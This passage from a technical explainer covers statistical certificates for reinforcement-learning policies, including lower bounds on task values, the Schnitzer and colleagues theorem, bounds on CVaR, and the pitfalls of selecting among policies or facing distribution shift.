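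Designers who worry about severe failures can also penalize them more heavily in the reward. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points instead of 10, a policy trained to maximize average reward will give up much more speed to avoid one. But a larger penalty does not ensure that failures are distributed fairly, because ten crashes in one town lower the mean as much as one crash in each of ten equally common towns.

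## Certifying a policy after training

Training for the tail can raise a policy's scores on its worst training tasks, but users also need to know how often it will perform well enough on new tasks. Collins and colleagues' theorem covers only mixtures of the training tasks, and most other guarantees so far concern whether training converges. A *certificate* is a statement, true with a chosen confidence, that a fixed policy reaches a threshold score on at least a given share of tasks.

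| | Training objective | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Training tasks and rollouts of a changing policy | A finished policy and its rollouts in newly drawn tasks |
| Output | A policy | A lower limit on the share of tasks where the policy is good enough |
| Main assumption | Training finds a good policy, and its performance carries over to new tasks | The test tasks are independent draws from the task distribution met in use |
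| Typical failure | The policy does badly on new tasks, without warning | The limit is too low to be useful, or the tasks change and it no longer holds |

Schnitzer and colleagues compute certificates from test rollouts alone, so their method works for any policy, whatever algorithm trained it.

### The share of tasks that reach a threshold

The user first chooses a threshold $b$, such as a success rate of 95%. The *safety* of policy $\pi$ at this threshold is the probability that a new task has a value of at least $b$:

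$$S_\pi(b) = \Pr_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_i(\pi) \ge b\right].$$

The table gives the safety of the three policies in the ten-task example.

| Threshold | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 90 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Which policy looks best depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 80, policies A and B look equally safe, although A scores 0 on the tenth task and B scores 30.

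In practice the task distribution is unknown, so testers draw $n$ tasks, run the policy several times in each, and calculate an $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\Pr\left[S_\pi(b) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the share of tasks below the threshold, and $\delta$ limits the chance that an unlucky test sample makes the certificate false. With $\delta = 0.01$, at most one certificate in a hundred should be wrong.

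### Bounding the value of one task

The first step is to find a lower bound on each test task's value that is wrong with probability at most $\beta$. If every rollout either succeeds or fails, Schnitzer and colleagues use the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which is the lowest success rate that would produce at least the observed number of successes with probability at least $\beta$. When all $m$ rollouts succeed, the bound is $\beta^{1/m}$. With $\beta = 0.0001$, this is 99.1% for 1,000 rollouts but only 91.2% for 100, so a task can't pass a 95% threshold on 100 rollouts.

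Several bounds apply when returns lie in a known range. *Hoeffding's inequality* uses only the range and the number of rollouts. The *empirical Bernstein bound* also uses the variance of the returns. A third bound comes from the *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality*, which limits how far the observed distribution of returns can be from the true one. This bound replaces a small share of the highest returns with the lowest possible return.

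Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1,000, and a sample of them is roughly normal with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the lower bounds fall below the sample mean by these amounts:

| | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 215 | 68 |
| DKW | 130 | 42 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 256 | 30 |

Schnitzer and colleagues found the same pattern on simulated robots. The Bernstein bound tended to be tightest with many rollouts, and the DKW bound was often best with few.

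These bounds are calculated from the whole return of each rollout. Testers see only the beginning of a task that never ends, so they must use a measure that can't get worse later, such as whether the robot has reached its goal. Discounted returns with negative rewards don't meet this condition, but testers can subtract the largest possible future loss from the return observed so far. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward is below −1, testers who stop after about 500 steps subtract only 0.65.

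### From the tested tasks to new ones

If testers knew each test task's value exactly, the second step would be simple. Suppose all 250 test tasks reach the threshold. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks were below it, the chance of drawing 250 that reach it would be $(1-\varepsilon)^{250}$. This chance is 0.01 when $\varepsilon = 0.018$, so testers could certify with 99% confidence that at least 98.2% of all tasks reach the threshold.

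But the testers have only lower bounds, and some may be wrong. With $\beta = 0.0001$, there is a 2.5% chance that at least one of the 250 is wrong, which is already more than the 1% allowed for the whole certificate. Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem therefore allows for a few wrong bounds. Let $k$ be the number of test tasks whose lower bound is below $b$, and let $j$ be the number of wrong bounds to allow among the rest. The theorem's $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

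$$\Pr\left[\text{Bin}(n-k,\,\beta) > j\right] + \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(n,\,\varepsilon) \le k + j\right] = \frac{\delta}{n+1},$$

where $\text{Bin}(n, p)$ is the number of times that an event of probability $p$ occurs in $n$ independent trials. The first term is the chance that more than $j$ of the bounds are wrong. The second is the chance that a sample of $n$ tasks contains at most $k+j$ bad ones when a share $\varepsilon$ of all tasks are bad. (The paper writes the equation in terms of $K = n - k - j$, the number of bounds that must be right.)

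Dividing $\delta$ by $n+1$ lets testers try every value of $j$ and keep the best result. There are at most $n+1$ values, so if each result has at most a $\delta/(n+1)$ chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most $\delta$.

In the example, $k = 0$ and the right-hand side is $0.01/251 = 0.0000398$. At least two wrong bounds must be allowed, because otherwise the first term alone would exceed this value. With $j = 2$, so that $K = n - 2$, the first term is 0.0000025. The second must then be 0.0000373, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.059$, so the theorem certifies 94.1% of tasks. Allowing three wrong bounds would lower this to 93.4%.

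The division by $n+1$ accounts for about half of the drop from 98.2%. Even with exact task values, it would lower the result to 96.0%.

For a threshold fixed in advance, a shorter argument avoids nearly all of the loss. Say that a task passes if its lower bound is at least $b$. A task whose true value is below $b$ can pass only if its bound is wrong, so the probability that a random task passes is at most

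$$S_\pi(b) + \beta\left(1 - S_\pi(b)\right).$$

If all 250 tasks pass, this probability is at least 98.2% with 99% confidence. Solving for $S_\pi(b)$ lowers the result by less than 0.001 percentage points. An occasional wrong bound therefore has very little effect on the result, and the theorem's figure is lower because of how its proof combines the errors. The number of rollouts still matters, because with too few, the lower bounds of good tasks fall below the threshold.

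The next table gives the largest share of tasks that testers can certify when every test task passes, with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$.

| Test tasks | Schnitzer and colleagues' theorem | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| 250 | 94.1% | 98.2% |

Only more tasks can raise these limits, not more rollouts, because a small sample of tasks provides little information about rare ones. The limits don't depend on network size or environment complexity.

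### Tests on bridges and simulated robots

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their theorem in four environments. The first was a grid world inspired by Khazad Dum, with two slippery bridges. The probability of slipping varied by task, between 20% and 30% on the left bridge and between 0% and 20% on the right. They compared two fixed policies, one that always took the left bridge and one that took the longer route over the right bridge. With 200 tasks and 1,000 rollouts per task, the certificates correctly ranked the right-bridge policy as safer.

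Two of the other environments used Cheetah and Walker, simulated robots whose mass and body size ranged from about 0.4 to 2.7 times normal. In the last environment, Zones, a robot had to follow instructions such as "avoid green and yellow until you reach purple, then avoid blue until you reach green". For these three, Schnitzer and colleagues varied the test data from 50 tasks with 100 rollouts each to 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, and repeated each test ten times.

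They compared the certificates with estimates of the true safety from 10 million rollouts per environment. The certified share was below the estimated share in every case. The two were closest at the thresholds that matter most for a certificate, those that most tasks reach. Calculating the certificate for one threshold took less than 0.02 seconds on average.

Ten repetitions are far too few to check a 1% error rate, and the paper averages the certificates across them, so the main evidence that the certificates are valid is the proof. But the experiments show that a realistic amount of test data gives useful limits, even for robots with continuous movements.

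### Two earlier methods

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier guarantee for new tasks, but it assumes that the policy's value on each test task is known exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this is rarely true. Treating estimates as exact can produce a false certificate. Suppose a policy succeeds 55% of the time on every task, the threshold is 60%, and testers run it ten times on each of 250 tasks. On about half of the tasks, it will succeed at least six times. A method that treats these results as exact would certify that the policy reaches the threshold on roughly 43% of tasks, even though its true success rate is below the threshold on all of them.

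*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) had already dealt with uncertain task values, but only for environments with a finite number of states and a known structure. For each test task, the method uses rollouts to estimate the probability of every possible transition between states, and puts an interval around each estimate. It then calculates the policy's value under the least favourable probabilities in those intervals, which gives a lower bound on the task's value.

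The method was tested on six problems, including one in which a drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying winds. The drone's policy was trained on 300 versions of the problem and tested on 300 others, with up to a million rollouts in each. The lowest bound among the test tasks was a 71.0% chance of success, and the true lowest value was 71.1%. The certificate put an upper bound of 2.7% on the share of tasks with a chance of success below 71.0%.

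Testers can also discard the worst few test tasks and set the threshold at the lowest bound among the rest. This raises the threshold, but it also raises the share of tasks that may fall below it.

| Test tasks discarded | Certified limit on tasks below the threshold | Share below it among 1,000 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The interval method fixes the number of discarded tasks in advance and gets the threshold from the data. The 2026 method does the reverse.

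The interval method's main weakness is that it must divide its allowed chance of error among all the transitions. The drone problem has 86,912 transitions. If the method estimated each one separately, each interval would be allowed only about a one-in-a-billion chance of error, which would make the intervals wide. On the two-bridge world, Schnitzer and colleagues got tighter certificates from rollouts than from intervals with the same data. On a larger version of the grid, the interval certificates became much looser, while the rollout certificates hardly changed. The interval method's one advantage is that it can certify never-ending tasks where performance may get worse later.

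### A whole task or a single episode

A certificate about task values, like CVaR over tasks, averages over the randomness within each task. Policy D from the earlier example therefore has a safety of 100% at a threshold of 75, even though a fifth of its episodes score zero.

Schnitzer and colleagues consider this acceptable when a policy runs many times in the same task. When a single failure may be unacceptable, they recommend certifying the next episode instead, by bounding the probability that one rollout in one new task reaches the threshold.

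The mathematics is simpler for a single episode because testers observe its return directly. If they run the policy once in each of 250 new tasks and it succeeds every time, they can certify a 98.2% chance of success in the next episode. The calculation is valid only with one rollout per task, because rollouts in the same task are not independent. For example, if a policy always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the others, testers learn no more from a thousand rollouts spread over ten tasks than from one rollout in each.

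When rollouts either succeed or fail, a certificate about tasks also implies one about episodes. If at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks have a success rate of at least $b$, then a new episode succeeds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,b$. Certifying that 98.2% of tasks have a success rate of at least 95% therefore guarantees that the next episode has at least about a 93.3% chance of success.

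### When a certificate no longer holds

A certificate applies only if the tasks the policy meets in use come from the same distribution as the test tasks. A robot tested in a simulator may face different tasks in a real warehouse, and Schnitzer and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The certificate still has some value if testers can ensure that no task becomes more than $c$ times as common, because the share of tasks below the threshold can then grow by at most a factor of $c$. With $c = 3$, the theorem's limit of 5.9% rises to 17.6%.

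Testers can also check several altered conditions directly. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes certificates for policies whose inner workings are hidden. The certificates bound the average of each performance measure, and the bounds hold jointly across several noise levels. The paper used 10,000 rollouts for each combination of policy and disturbance. A certificate covers only the disturbances that testers thought to include.

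Poor results after deployment can indicate that the tasks have changed. If at most 5.9% of tasks are below the threshold, the chance of five or more of the first 20 falling below it is at most about 0.5%. An operator who saw this would have good reason to stop relying on the certificate.

**The test tasks are not independent.** Testing 250 roads in one town gives less evidence about a country's roads than testing 250 drawn from the whole country. Tasks chosen by RoML, DRATS or another sampler that favours hard tasks cause a similar problem because they no longer represent the original distribution, so testers have to draw new tasks from that distribution.

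Some benchmarks use a fixed list of tasks that isn't drawn from a larger distribution. Meta-World, for example, has fifty tasks, and testers can bound the policy's value on each one separately. To have 99% confidence in all fifty bounds at once, they can set $\beta = 0.01/50 = 0.0002$ for each. But good results on these tasks give no statistical guarantee for a fifty-first. Similarly, testing a language model on three kinds of puzzle gives no guarantee for a fourth kind, even with thousands of puzzles of each kind tested.

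The theorem covers a single threshold chosen before seeing the results. If testers try 20 thresholds and report the one that looks best, they must divide $\delta$ by 20. When all 250 tasks pass, this lowers the figure certified by the shorter argument from 98.2% to 97.0%.

Any further training changes the policy and so requires a new certificate. A meta-reinforcement learning policy that adapts only through its memory still counts as fixed, as long as every test rollout starts with an empty memory and includes the whole adaptation period.

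### Choosing the best of many policies

Developers usually train several policies, or save many versions of one, and release whichever does best in tests. If they also use those test results for the certificate, its stated confidence is wrong. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) illustrates this with 100 copies of the same policy. Each copy gets a slightly different performance bound because its rollouts are random. The copy with the best bound is no better than the others, but its bound is likely to be too optimistic.

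Suppose that 100 policies each reach the threshold on exactly 98% of tasks, that testers try each one on its own 250 tasks, and that they know the task values exactly. A policy passes all its tests with probability $0.98^{250} = 0.0064$, and it then gets a certificate for 98.2% of tasks, which is slightly too high. For one policy this happens less than 1% of the time, as promised. The chance that at least one of the 100 gets a false certificate is

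$$1 - (1 - 0.0064)^{100} = 47\%.$$

The excess is small in this example because all 100 policies are nearly good enough, but the confidence is 53% instead of 99%.

One solution is to divide $\delta$ by the number of policies. The chance that any of 100 certificates is false is then at most $100 \times 0.0001 = 1\%$, even if testers use the same tasks for all the policies. A policy that passes 250 tests now gets a certificate for 96.4% of tasks. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) applies this correction to a choice among three policies. Its method chooses the policy whose value has the highest lower bound, and in one set of tests it always chose the best one.

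The other solution is to choose a policy with one set of tasks and certify it with another. The full 98.2% then applies again, but the chosen policy must be tested on 250 more tasks. This usually takes little effort in a simulator but may take a lot with real robots.

If developers keep retraining and retesting until a policy passes, each attempt is another chance of a false certificate, even with fresh tasks. They therefore need to divide $\delta$ among the attempts. They could allow 0.5% for the first attempt, 0.25% for the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 1% however many attempts they make.

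Developers who only need to know which policies are better can compare them directly. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks many robot policies by running more tests on those that are hard to tell apart, while limiting the chance of any wrong ranking. A ranking does not certify that a policy is good, because even the best one may be poor. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) similarly criticizes tests that report only the odds ratio between two policies, since two bad policies can have the same ratio as two good ones.

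### Bounding the mean of the tail

None of these certificates limits how bad the failures are. If 5% of tasks may fall below the threshold, a policy could score just under it on those tasks or fail them completely. A lower bound on CVaR over tasks would be more informative.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, derive such bounds from the DKW inequality. With $n$ samples and confidence $1-\delta$, the true share of outcomes at or below any value differs from the observed share by at most

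$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The CVaR of the worst distribution within this limit is a lower bound on the true CVaR. That distribution moves a share $\Delta$ of the probability from the highest outcomes to the lowest possible one.

Budde and colleagues apply the method to the outcomes of single runs. It can also be applied to tasks by using each task's lower bound in place of its value. As in the shorter argument above, wrong bounds add at most $\beta$ to the share of tasks below any level, so $\Delta + \beta$ replaces $\Delta$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100 and all 250 test tasks have a lower bound of exactly 80. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.0001$, $\Delta + \beta$ is 0.103. The lower bound on CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ is then

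$$\frac{0.103 \times 0 + (0.2 - 0.103) \times 80}{0.2} = 38.8.$$

This bound is low for a policy that has done well on every task tested. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is zero, because the pessimistic distribution fills the whole tail with tasks with a score of zero. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the DKW method requires about 1,060 test tasks to give a bound above zero.

A certificate with one threshold does much better here. If at most 1.8% of tasks are below 80, the worst case is that they all score 0 and the rest of the tail scores 80. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ is then at least

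$$\frac{(0.2 - 0.018) \times 80}{0.2} \approx 73,$$

and with $\alpha = 0.05$ it is at least 51. The DKW bound is weaker because it covers every threshold at once, with the same margin for the extremes as for the middle of the distribution. In return, users can choose the threshold after seeing the results, and they can bound the mean, the quantiles and CVaR together without dividing $\delta$.

In one of Budde and colleagues' examples, a 17-billion-state model that counts random draws, the interval for the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.3$ narrowed from between 4.56 and 10.14 after 100 runs to between 7.28 and 9.21 after 1,000.

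Other researchers have tried to get tighter bounds from the same number of samples. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) replaces the DKW inequality with other statistical tests of how well a distribution fits the data, and uses them to bound CVaR and other measures of the tail. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that this approach still often overestimates risk. It describes a later method that gets tighter bounds by estimating the tail directly and then adding a correction.

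*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) allows the samples to come from a different distribution if the difference between the two distributions has a known limit. In principle, this could extend a bound from a simulator to the real world, but the limit would be difficult to establish.

Bounding CVaR over tasks is also a nested simulation problem, which financial researchers have studied. *A confidence interval procedure for expected shortfall risk measurement via two-level simulation* (2010) gives a confidence interval for CVaR, also called expected shortfall, when the expected loss in each market scenario must itself be estimated. Zhu, Liu and Kuang (2025) report that this procedure made such estimates significantly more efficient by using techniques for identifying the best or worst of many simulated options.

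### Certifying a policy trained for the tail

A developer can combine training for the tail with certification by training a policy with CVaR or the worst-task objective, choosing the final version, and then testing it on new tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues did this in their work on the interval method, where one of their two training methods was meta-reinforcement learning with the worst-task objective. They certified the resulting policies in the same way as those from the other method.

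The choice of $\alpha$ in training is related to the share of tasks the developer hopes to certify. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.05$ is the mean of the worst 5% of task values, which can't exceed the highest of those values. So if CVaR is at least $b$, at least 95% of tasks reach $b$. The converse doesn't hold. If 2% of tasks are impossible and score 0, and the policy scores 80 on the rest, then 98% of tasks reach a threshold of 80 but CVaR is only 48. A developer who needs only the certificate can therefore accept a policy with a poor CVaR.

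Developers can also train for the wrong threshold. A policy like C, which the worst-task objective selects, reaches 30 on every task and 80 on none. If users need 80, policy A is the better choice by this measure, even though it fails the tenth task completely. Developers should therefore decide on the threshold before they choose a training objective.

A single threshold can be too strict for tasks that allow only low returns, such as the tenth task. If testers know the best achievable return on each task, they can certify the return gap instead. In the ten-task example, policy B is within 20 points of the best return on all ten tasks, policy A on nine, and policy C on one. If testers use the best returns seen so far, the certificate will understate the gap on any task where a higher return is possible.

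When tasks are scarce, developers have to divide them between training and testing. Training on more tasks may give a better policy, but testing on more allows a stronger certificate. If a policy passes every test, 100 test tasks are enough to certify 95.5% of tasks under the shorter argument, and 300 to certify 98.5%. Developers with a simulator can avoid this tradeoff by drawing new tasks for both.

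Little evidence so far shows whether training for the tail leads to better certificates. In the grid world, the more cautious route had the better certificate, but Schnitzer and colleagues chose both routes by hand. Their Cheetah and Walker policies came from ordinary policy-gradient training, with no tail-trained versions for comparison. A direct test would train the same network with the average objective and with CVaR, then certify both on the same new tasks at several thresholds.
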